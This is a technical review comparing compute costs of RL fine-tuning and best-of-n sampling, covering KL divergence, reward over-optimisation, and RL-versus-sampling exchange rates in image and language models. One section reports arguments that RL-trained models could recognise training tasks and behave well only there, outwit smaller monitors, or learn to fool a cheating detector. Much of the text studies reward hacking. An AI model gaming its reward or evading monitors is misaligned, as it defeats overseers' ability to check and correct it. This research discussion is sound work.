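The best way to divide compute between training stages can also change with model size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that the best share for RL rose from about 20% to about 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. A fair comparison would therefore tune both techniques at each budget, which takes more compute.

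Scores from partway through a long run raise a similar problem. METR notes that someone who expects to work for a week will approach a task differently from someone who expects to work for a day, so the first day of a week-long run may understate what a one-day run could achieve. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

### Should safety techniques use more compute?

The strongest argument against comparing safety techniques at equal compute is that they are valuable because they can use more of it. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that solutions to AI safety should improve as they get more compute. Its title refers to the Bitter Lesson, AI researcher Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that take advantage of growing compute eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge.

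One of the essay's examples is debate, where a longer exchange should give people more confidence that the debaters are being honest. Another is Scientist AI, a safeguard proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its estimates of the risk of catastrophe would become more accurate the longer it computes. On this view, penalising techniques for using a lot of compute could lead researchers to discard the ones that will matter most.

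In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown (2025) presented a related argument by the AI researcher Stephen McAleer, who was absent, and added some disagreements. McAleer expects models trained with large amounts of RL to become more capable, more focused on goals and harder to align with human intentions. A little safety training at the end may not be enough, because a model could learn to recognise the training tasks and behave well only on them. Smaller, more trustworthy models may also be inadequate monitors, because the larger model could eventually outsmart them.

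McAleer therefore wants safety training to happen during RL and to grow with it. In one proposal, a grader learns to detect cheating while another model learns to fool it. This requires knowing when the grader is wrong, so the grader might be reliable only on tasks where people can check the answer.

Brown agrees that more capable models make the problem harder, but thinks RL amplifies familiar problems, such as models exploiting flaws in their reward, rather than creating a fundamentally new one. Brown also thinks smaller models may be able to monitor larger ones, because monitoring is an easier task.

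The argument that safety should grow with compute is about how much safety improves as the budget increases, which a test at one budget can't show. The discussion's loss at nine calls therefore doesn't refute the argument, and its heavy use of compute doesn't support it. If voting scored 80% at 27 calls, the discussion would be worth having at that budget if it scored 82%, but not if it scored 79%. Researchers have to test larger budgets to find out which method scores higher there.

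Khatri and colleagues found that RL methods which look better with little compute can be worse with a lot. They describe a model's score R after C units of training compute as:

R = R₀ + (L − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

Here R₀ is the score before training, L is the ceiling the score approaches, M is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and s controls how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, two methods both have R₀ = 0 and s = 1. The first has L = 50% and M = 1, and the second has L = 60% and M = 2. The first method leads 25% to 20% with 1 unit of compute, they tie at 40% with 4 units, and the second leads 53% to 47% with 16 units.

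Testing a whole range of compute budgets takes a lot of compute, and the experiments by Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. But in their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. That result comes from training on mathematics problems, and AISI still lists predicting high-compute results from low-compute runs as an open question for agents.

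Researchers often plot these curves with compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies compute by the same amount. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that a straight line on such a chart means the compute required rises exponentially as performance improves. In the invented example, voting gained 3 points when the calls tripled from three to nine. If that pattern continued, the next 3 points would take 27 calls and the 3 after that would take 81.

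Reducing the compute a technique needs doesn't necessarily change this pattern. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that improvements in AI algorithms may cut the compute needed by a constant factor without changing how fast it grows. If each call used a third as much compute, voting would score 3 points higher at the same budget, but each further 3 points would still require tripling the compute. *The Sweet Lesson* calls for techniques that keep improving with compute, so a one-off reduction wouldn't be enough.

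More compute can also make a technique less safe. A comment on *The Sweet Lesson* gives the example of training a model against a reward model. The reward keeps rising, but the quality it is meant to measure eventually falls as the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The essay allows for this by requiring that a technique be safe in the ideal limit, with as much compute as it could use. It suggests that theorists work out what happens in the limit while experimenters check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions.

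McAleer's argument needs a further test because the monitored model is also becoming more capable. A monitor might catch more attacks as its own compute increases and still fall behind. To test this, researchers would have to vary the monitor's compute and the monitored model's capability separately. The results would show how much more compute a monitor needs each time the monitored model improves, which would also test Brown's view that small monitors can keep up.

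## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared by distance from the original model

Best-of-n and RL fine-tuning can use the same reward model, so researchers have often compared them. Many of these comparisons match the two methods by KL divergence, a measure of how far each moves the answers from the original model's. Even when the methods are matched this way, the compute they use can differ by a factor of hundreds.

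KL divergence compares the probability of each answer before and after a method changes the model's output. If p is the original probability and q the new one, KL divergence is the average of ln(q/p) over answers drawn from the new distribution. If a method discards the worse half of a model's answers and keeps the rest in the same proportions, each remaining answer becomes twice as likely, so the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The same calculation applies to best-of-n because it also changes which answers users receive.

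Developers usually want this distance to be small because the original model has abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. A small distance suggests that the model has kept them, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Many methods therefore aim to maximise:

average reward − β × KL divergence

In RL fine-tuning with a KL penalty, β sets how strongly the objective penalizes distance from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Training approximates this solution. Because the objective penalizes KL divergence, researchers usually plot reward against it and prefer the method with the higher curve.

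### How far best-of-n moves

Best-of-n's distance from the original model can be derived from how much it changes the probability of each answer. If u is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given one, then u for a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives n × u^(n−1), the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an answer at u. With n = 16, an answer at the top becomes 16 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

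The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Among the answers that best-of-n selects, ln u averages −1/n, so:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. The derivation assumes the model never gives the same answer twice. In their simplest example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer prefers 1. With enough samples, best-of-n almost always returns 1, which nearly doubles that answer's probability. The true distance therefore never exceeds 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 for 16 samples and keeps growing as more are added.

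The formula is accurate for long, open-ended answers, where any particular wording is very unlikely. If no answer has a probability above one in 100,000, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.005. The formula is less accurate when the highest-scoring answer is likely to appear several times among the n samples, as with a question about the capital of France. Because it can only overstate the distance, published curves that rely on it may make best-of-n look worse than it is.

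### Equal distance at unequal compute

The table gives the distance calculated from the formula for several values of n. The win rate, n/(n + 1), is the largest share of comparisons against a single answer that best-of-n can win when its own scorer is the judge. The last column assumes a reward model as large as the model that writes the answers, as in the earlier worked example.

| Samples | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most | Compute per question (plain answer = 1) |
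|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 8 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 32 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 128 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 512 |

Going from 16 samples to 256 takes sixteen times the compute and raises the distance from 1.84 to 4.55. A model trained with RL to either distance still writes one answer per question. Its extra compute is used in training, where the distance can grow much faster. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that KL divergence rises roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there is no KL penalty. At that rate, the same increase in distance would take only about 1.6 times as many steps.

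Best-of-n cannot practically reach some distances. Moving 20 units from the original model would require more than a billion samples per question, while an RL run could get there by training for longer.

Equal distance doesn't mean equal compute even between two sampling methods. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which samples answers one at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a share w of the model's answers reach it, the method needs 1/w samples on average, moves a distance of ln(1/w) and wins 1 − w/2 of comparisons with a single answer. These formulas give the following results for long answers:

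| Method | KL divergence | Average samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 16 | 94.1% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same distance | 1.84 | 6.3 | 92.0% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same samples | 2.77 | 16 | 96.9% |

In this example, best-of-n does better than rewind-and-repeat at equal distance from the original model but worse at equal compute, so a ranking by distance can be the reverse of a ranking by compute. Rewind-and-repeat has a further difficulty in practice, because the developer must know in advance which score marks the top sixteenth of answers to each question.

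### The 2022 experiment

Much of the evidence on best-of-n and RL at equal distance comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They studied how the true quality of answers changes as a method optimises harder against an imperfect reward model. Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher in each pair. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

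In the main experiments, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers. Best-of-n and RL, using the PPO algorithm, both tried to raise the proxy's score, and Gao and colleagues tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted both separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models could withstand more optimisation.

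RL improved the gold score more slowly than best-of-n per unit of KL divergence, and its gold score began to fall at a greater divergence. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the original model, while each RL step starts from wherever the last one ended. Some of RL's movement may be unrelated to reward. For example, a model could change its wording in ways that add distance without changing the score from either reward model.

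This ranking is useful to a developer who worries about losing the original model's abilities and believes that KL divergence measures that loss well. It doesn't show that best-of-n takes less compute, because an RL-trained model still answers with one sample, even if it has moved further from the original for the same gain. The experiment didn't measure either method's compute, and finding how much each needs to reach the same answer quality requires comparing the quality of their answers directly.

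Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results looked much more alike. RL's gold score was lower than best-of-n's at first but reached a higher peak. Which method ranked higher therefore depended on what was held equal, and neither comparison accounted for compute.

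### When more samples make answers worse

The fall in gold score, known as over-optimisation or reward hacking, happens because best-of-n selects partly for quality and partly for the reward model's mistakes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

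Random scoring errors alone don't necessarily make answers worse. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. If best-of-n picks an answer that scores 2 points above the mean, its true quality will on average be 1 point above the mean. More samples still improve the answer, but its true quality rises only half as much as its score.

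Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to associate length with quality. Longer answers may be better among ordinary answers, but selecting strongly for length eventually produces answers that are long without being good.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small proxy chose "A sponge". With 100, it chose an answer about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The gold score recovered with 3,000 samples, so the pattern is clear only in averages over many questions.

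With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, best-of-16 raises true quality by 0.72. The gain peaks at 0.80 with about 150 samples, so roughly nine times the compute adds 0.08. With 22,000 samples, the gain falls to 0.60.

Over-optimisation can start at quite small values of n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is a realistic rate of disagreement between people.

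A comparison at equal compute can therefore be unfair to best-of-n if the budget is large. In the earlier worked example, RL used 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for a million practice answers. A developer with only 1,000 questions could use that compute to generate about 3,000 samples per question. With the invented numbers above, best-of-3,000 would gain 0.72, the same as best-of-16, while best-of-150 would gain 0.80 with a twentieth of the compute. Researchers should compare the methods using the number of samples that works best within the budget and, since RL can over-optimise too, RL's best checkpoint.

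Finding the best n requires some measure of true quality, such as human judgements on a set of test questions. Khalaf and colleagues showed that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once, so a developer who finds a peak needn't look for another. Their method, HedgeTune, locates the peak using examples with both proxy and true scores.

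### When best-of-n is optimal

Best-of-n is close to optimal if the goal is a high reward at a small distance from the original model. In examples worked out by Beirami and colleagues, its win rate at each distance was nearly the highest possible. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the bound on best-of-n's distance to connect the method with the ideal solution of KL-constrained RL as answers become very long. But these results don't show how close a real RL training run gets to the ideal, and they leave out the number of samples that best-of-n needs.

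The results are less favourable when the goal is high true quality and the reward model makes mistakes. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measured a reward model's error as its average squared difference from true quality on the original model's answers. They also measured coverage, or how likely the original model is to produce the answers a better model would give. If the better model is 50 times as likely as the original to give each of its answers, their coverage number C is 50.

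Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that uses only samples and scores falls short of the better model by at least a quarter of the square root of C times the squared error. With C = 50 and a squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale of true quality. More samples can't remove it, because it comes from missing information about what people want.

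Best-of-n can reach this limit only if coverage meets a strict condition and n is well chosen. Huang and colleagues proposed a more complicated method, InferenceTimePessimism, which reaches the limit under more general conditions and restricts the harm from extra samples. On school arithmetic with one reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as they added samples, while the accuracy of their method didn't fall.

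Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by judging it on win rate instead of average quality. They argue that developers often train and test reward models on pairs of answers, so a numerical "true quality" may not mean much. They measured the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong answer from a pair. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n is then optimal up to a logarithmic factor in both its win rate and the number of samples it needs. They also point out that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated method, either in quality or in samples used.

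The choice between these goals matters for safety because a disastrous answer lowers win rate no more than one that is slightly worse than its rival. If one answer in a thousand is disastrous, win rate falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but those rare answers could dominate average quality if the quality scale reflects how bad they are. A developer trying to prevent rare, serious failures should be cautious about relying on the result for win rates.

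### Softer ways to choose

Too many samples can make best-of-n worse, even when it is optimal for win rate. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from a fixed top share of the answers instead. For a top share of one sixteenth, a developer could draw 256 answers and pick one of the best 16 at random. Drawing 1,024 and picking from the best 64 would give almost the same distribution, so the extra compute would do no harm but add almost nothing. Rewind-and-repeat would produce this distribution with an average of 16 samples if the developer knew the right threshold.

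Soft best-of-n also adds some randomness by drawing n answers and picking one with probability proportional to e^(reward/λ), so higher-scoring answers are more likely to be picked. A small λ makes it behave like ordinary best-of-n, and a large one like drawing a single random answer. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that this softening reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

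Soft best-of-n uses the same compute as ordinary best-of-n for the same n. With enough samples, it approaches the ideal solution of KL-penalised RL without training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the remaining KL divergence from that ideal is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes 14 samples per question at λ = 0.5 and about 370 at λ = 0.2, where the model being imitated is more strongly optimised.

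Khalaf and colleagues proposed another variant, Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a randomly chosen n. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average reward. A developer can make the optimisation weaker or stronger by changing one setting, whereas RL would need a new training run each time.

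### How data limits useful compute

Better selection rules can't make up for a reward model that has learned too little. Gao and colleagues found that more preference data led to higher gold scores, but they didn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

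√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The square root of a logarithm appears because choosing a good answer is like picking the highest of many random numbers. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of m independent answers is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average for large m. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can at most identify the best of those. A limit on K restricts the gain in a similar way, because it limits how strongly the method can favour the answers it scores highest.

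Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, plain ln M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57%. The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The fit was somewhat worse when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

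Developers can use the formula to estimate how many samples are worth drawing. Best-of-n's distance is roughly ln n, so raising K above ln M means drawing more samples than the data can support. The useful n can therefore grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to the question. Beyond that point, collecting more preference data would help more than drawing more samples.

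The same pattern held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of KL-penalised RL, which they simulated by reweighting the sampled answers. They didn't train a model with RL, so the experiment provides no evidence about how much compute RL needs. But the formula shows that best-of-n's compute rises quickly. When data isn't the limit, doubling the gain requires four times the distance from the original model, which for best-of-n means going from 16 samples per question to about 4,200. An RL-trained model would also have to move four times as far, but only during training.

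## How many samples reinforcement learning is worth

A developer choosing between best-of-n and RL fine-tuning needs to know their exchange rate, which Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured for image generators. If A(n) is the accuracy of best-of-n and a is the accuracy of one answer from the RL-trained model, then:

exchange rate = the smallest n for which A(n) ≥ a

Suppose the original model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly and the RL-trained model has a 70% chance. With a selector that always picks a correct answer when there is one, the original model reaches 66% accuracy with three samples and 76% with four, so the exchange rate is 4. A less reliable selector would need more samples. If accuracy levels off below 70% as samples are added, no number of samples is enough and there is no exchange rate.

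The break-even volume adds the cost of training. Let T be the compute used for RL, c the compute for writing one answer and s the compute for scoring one:

break-even volume = T / (n(c + s) − c)

The denominator is the compute RL saves on each question. RL takes less total compute than best-of-n only above this volume. The formula works for any n, but the two methods are equal in quality only when n is the exchange rate.

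### The image experiment

Bhatnagar used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, and a public version trained with Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to image models. The reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image has the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in the prompt. RL had raised the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Both versions take the same time to generate an image.

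The test had 398 new prompts in GenEval's style. Of these, 258 combined familiar objects in harder ways and 140 used everyday objects that the reward can't recognise. Each model drew 32 images per prompt, and 128 for the 156 prompts where either model got at most four of 32 right. Bhatnagar averaged over every possible set of n images and interpolated between values of n, so the exchange rates below can be fractions.

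The experiment kept the picker, which chooses among the n images, separate from the judges, which decide whether the chosen image is correct. If one model both picked and judged, best-of-n would get credit for every chosen image that the model wrongly accepted. The practical picker was an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model (a language model that can also read images) that answered one yes-or-no question about each image. One judge was a different vision-language model, which answered separate questions about the objects, counts, colours and positions. The other was an object detector that followed GenEval's rules. An image counted as correct only if both judges passed it. Bhatnagar also calculated results for a perfect picker, which uses the judges' verdicts to choose a correct image whenever there is one.

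Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote down the picker, the budget of 16 images and a single main test. The test compared the best of 16 images, as chosen by the practical picker, with one RL image. Fixing these choices in advance ruled out trying many budgets and pickers and reporting the most striking result. The plan was a time-stamped file in a private repository, which is weaker evidence than an entry in a public registry.

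| Method | Correct according to both judges |
|---|---|
| One image, original model | 41.2% |
| One image, RL-trained model | 68.0% |
| Best-of-16, original model, practical picker | 58.8% |
| Best-of-32, original model, practical picker | 60.3% |
| Best-of-16, original model, perfect picker | 75.6% |
| Best-of-16, RL-trained model, practical picker | 77.8% |

With a perfect picker, the exchange rate was 7.5 images from the original model to one RL image (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). With the practical picker, even 32 images weren't enough to match one RL image. In the main test, best-of-16 scored 9.3 points below one RL image. The original model had drawn at least one correct image for 75.6% of the prompts, but the picker overlooked many of these correct images.

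The size of this gap differed between the two judges, so Bhatnagar asked people to check it. Three labellers, none of them an author, made 6,371 judgements over the whole study, generally without knowing which model had drawn an image. In the first check, they found the best-of-16 image correct for 70.4% of prompts and the RL image for 75.9%, a gap of 5.5 points. A second check, with a new random draw and a plan fixed beforehand, gave a gap of 6.5 points. The intervals for both gaps exclude zero. A picker with 38 billion parameters narrowed the second gap to 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, though its benefit was much smaller on the automatic judges' scores when Bhatnagar averaged over all possible draws.

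In a third check, people picked the images themselves, looking through up to eight from the original model for each prompt until they found a correct one. They succeeded for 79.1% of prompts and judged the same percentage of the RL model's images correct. The same person saw a prompt's images one after another, which may have slightly favoured the original model.

Results for a second image generator, FLUX.1-dev, were similar. Its exchange rate with a perfect picker was 6.4, and best-of-16 with the practical picker scored 8.1 points lower than one RL image. Only the automatic judges have assessed these images.

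### An average of two different cases

The exchange rate of 7.5 is for all prompts together, but the rate differs greatly between prompts. About a fifth of the prompts (79) specify a position, such as "a crown right of a sunflower". For 52% of these, a person found a correct image among eight from the original model, while a single RL image was correct for 92%. On the other prompts, a person choosing from three of the original model's images could match one RL image.

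By the automatic judges, the exchange rate with a perfect picker was 3.9 on prompts that didn't specify a position and above 32 on prompts that did. In every human comparison, whether the picker was a person or one of the models, RL led by 34 to 48 points on prompts that specified a position, and the original model was level or ahead on the others. Best-of-16 led by 18 points on prompts that asked for specific numbers of two kinds of object.

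The overall ranking therefore depends on what share of a test's prompts ask for a position. In the first human check, best-of-16 was 36.7 points behind on those prompts and 2.2 points ahead on the rest. With those gaps, the two methods would have tied overall if about 6% of the prompts had asked for a position.

More samples help little with positions because the original model rarely draws the right layout. Image generators of this kind start from random noise and remove it in steps, and the early steps set the layout. On 33 prompts where RL helped a lot, Bhatnagar used the RL-trained model for the first eight of 40 steps and the original model for the rest. This kept 89% of RL's gain, while the reverse order kept 30%.

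With up to 128 tries per prompt, the RL-trained model solved 20 prompts that the original model didn't, and the original model solved 3 that the RL-trained model didn't. With 1,024 tries, the original model solved 10 of those 20. Most of the other 10 combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. Sampling hundreds of images per prompt is hardly a practical substitute for RL, even on the 10 prompts the original model did solve.

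### How the judge can decide the ranking

On the 796 images from the first human check, one automatic judge put RL far ahead and the other put best-of-16 very slightly ahead.

| Judge | Best-of-16 | One RL image | Correct images passed (best-of-16 / RL) | Wrong images passed (best-of-16 / RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | – | – |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
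| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |

The detector judge was biased against best-of-16, rejecting about a fifth of the correct best-of-16 images but only a tenth of the correct RL images. Most of this difference came from prompts that mention colours, where the judge uses the same colour classifier as the reward. RL had trained the model to draw colours that this classifier recognises. The shared classifier explains only part of the difference, because the judge still rejected correct images from the two methods at different rates when Bhatnagar replaced that classifier with one trained elsewhere.

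The vision-language judge passed too many wrong images from best-of-16. The picker, also a vision-language model, had chosen each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have mistakes that such models miss. Wrong images that the judge passed added about 10 points to the score for best-of-16 and 4.5 to the score for RL, which was enough to hide the 5.5-point gap that people saw. Making the judge stricter barely helped. In the second check, it put best-of-16 ahead by 3.5 points, while people put it 6.5 behind.

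The evidence of bias is stronger for the lenient vision-language judge than for the harsh detector. After correction for multiple tests, only the vision-language judge differed significantly from people. But each judge erred in the same direction in both checks, and GenEval's official code and the reward itself showed the same bias against best-of-16 as the detector. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge of a different kind from both the reward and the picker, or checking by hand the images that the picker selects. Testing a judge on random images isn't enough, because best-of-n selects unusual ones.

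### When training pays for itself

Drawing one image takes 1.75 seconds on an A100, a common type of GPU, and the practical picker adds 0.04 seconds per image. Best-of-16 therefore takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, while RL needs only one image and saves 26.95 seconds. Training for 1,000 GPU-hours uses 3.6 million GPU-seconds, which is what RL saves over about 134,000 prompts.

The break-even volume rises in proportion to training compute and falls as n grows. The table's best-of-4 figures come from applying the formula to the same timings, and the other figures are Bhatnagar's.

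| Training cost (GPU-hours) | Prompts to break even with best-of-4 | With best-of-16 | With best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66,000 | 13,400 | 6,500 |
| 1,000 | 660,000 | 133,700 | 64,700 |
| 2,000 | 1.3 million | 267,300 | 129,500 |
| 4,000 | 2.7 million | 534,700 | 258,900 |

The owner of the Flow-GRPO code estimated that training this model takes about 2,000 GPU-hours. A newer method reached a similar GenEval score in about 90 hours on faster GPUs. If each of those 90 hours counts as three A100 hours, RL would break even with best-of-16 after 36,000 prompts.

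Best-of-16 can also use less compute. In one variant, the picker selects the best two images from rough previews after 16 of the 40 steps, and the model finishes only those two. This variant took 15.1 seconds and matched the accuracy of full best-of-16, which would raise the break-even volume for 1,000 GPU-hours to about 270,000. But Bhatnagar chose that setting after seeing the test results, and the setting chosen in advance lost 7.2 points.

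All these calculations make best-of-16 look better than it is, because it is less accurate than the RL-trained model even when it takes less compute. A second task, drawing images that contain requested text, allows a fairer comparison. The reward for this task is a program that reads the text in the image, and the same program is also good at picking the best sample. The exchange rate was 5.6, as measured by the vision-language judge alone. If reading the text takes negligible time, 1,000 GPU-hours of training would break even after about 450,000 prompts, with similar accuracy from both methods.

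### Language models over many tries

Research on language models mostly uses problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics, and measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect picker. A debate began when Yue, Chen and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that RL training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k when k is large. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They inferred that RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions it can already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

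An invented example shows how both can happen at once. A model has two strategies and uses each half the time. The first always solves three quarters of the problems, and the second always solves only the other quarter, so every problem has a 50% chance of being solved per attempt. RL rewards the first strategy more often, and the model comes to use it 90% of the time. Pass@1 rises from 50% to 70%. With ten attempts, the original model solves 99.9% of problems and the RL-trained model only 91%, because it rarely tries the second strategy. Yet the exchange rate for one answer is 2, since two attempts by the original model solve 75% of problems.

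*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) proved a general version of this. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any update that raises pass@1 lowers success on at least one problem. The proof depends on that assumption, because a strategy that worked at least as well as the others on every problem would allow a gain with no loss.

Measurements on real models vary more. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared models with 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after RL, averaging over six benchmarks. RL raised pass@1 from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 38% to 55% for the larger. With 64 attempts, each model's scores before and after RL were within a point of each other.

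Many reported cases of the original model overtaking its RL-trained version may be due to chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public RL-trained models at their usual length limits. Only one showed a reliable crossing, and that result was narrow and no longer held after a correction for testing several models. A cleaner test used 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their originals somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but trailed by only 2 points at 128 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

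Chen Yang traced the losses to a small minority of problems. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the 2–3% of problems it could no longer solve, the trained model usually kept repeating one wrong answer. Other problems of similar difficulty became several times easier. Four RL runs from another small model fell behind that original model after about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

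Length limits can also distort the exchange rate. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model ran out of space on 31% of its answers, while one RL-trained version did so on 12%. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared twenty RL-trained models with their originals. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from how often the models finished their answers. On problems where RL had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the originals scored 44% and the RL-trained models 68%, but the originals scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. A developer might therefore do better with one long answer from the original model than with several short ones, so an exchange rate should count tokens as well as samples.

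Once the original models had enough space, RL mostly helped them answer correctly more often on problems they could already solve. Shan Yang also counted problems that one model solved and the other got wrong in all eight attempts. The net gain from these problems was at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, come closest to measuring Bhatnagar's exchange rate for language models. They fitted a rule of this form:

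samples from the original model ≈ α × (samples from the RL-trained model)^β

Under the rule, one RL answer is worth α answers from the original model. α ranged from 2.3 to 7.0 across seven models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, assuming a perfect picker and sampling settings chosen for each model. With β = 0.6, the advantage of RL shrinks as both models get more attempts. For a 7-billion-parameter model with α = 2.6, sixteen RL answers are worth about 14 from the original. These rates are rough because the rule's predictions were typically wrong by 3 to 5 percentage points.

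How the final answer is picked matters here too. When Sun and colleagues replaced the perfect picker with majority voting on MATH-500, four of the seven original models, using up to 16 answers, stayed more than 5 points below their RL-trained versions' best voting scores. RL had made the right answer more common, while the original models often produced it too rarely for it to win a vote.

On some tasks, the starting model doesn't catch up with the RL-trained model even when a perfect picker chooses among its answers. *AuXSpec* (2026) used RL to train a model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. The starting model solved 85.7% of problems with 256 attempts, while the RL-trained model solved 88.2% with eight, so each RL-trained attempt was worth more than 32 from the starting model. With 256 attempts each, the RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model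 didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

Whether RL improves pass@k at large k seems to depend on the training problems and the starting model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains at pass@128 only on tasks that earlier training had covered thinly, and only when the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary RL slightly lowered average pass@256, while RL with a curriculum enabled models to solve some problems that the original models hadn't. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL lowered pass@32 when it followed training on worked examples, but raised it when applied directly to a model still in pre-training.

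The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning (RL) is worth fewer than ten samples from the original model on familiar mathematics, if a perfect picker chooses among them, and many more on tasks where the original model rarely succeeds. Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to much larger models or longer RL runs.

### From images to alignment

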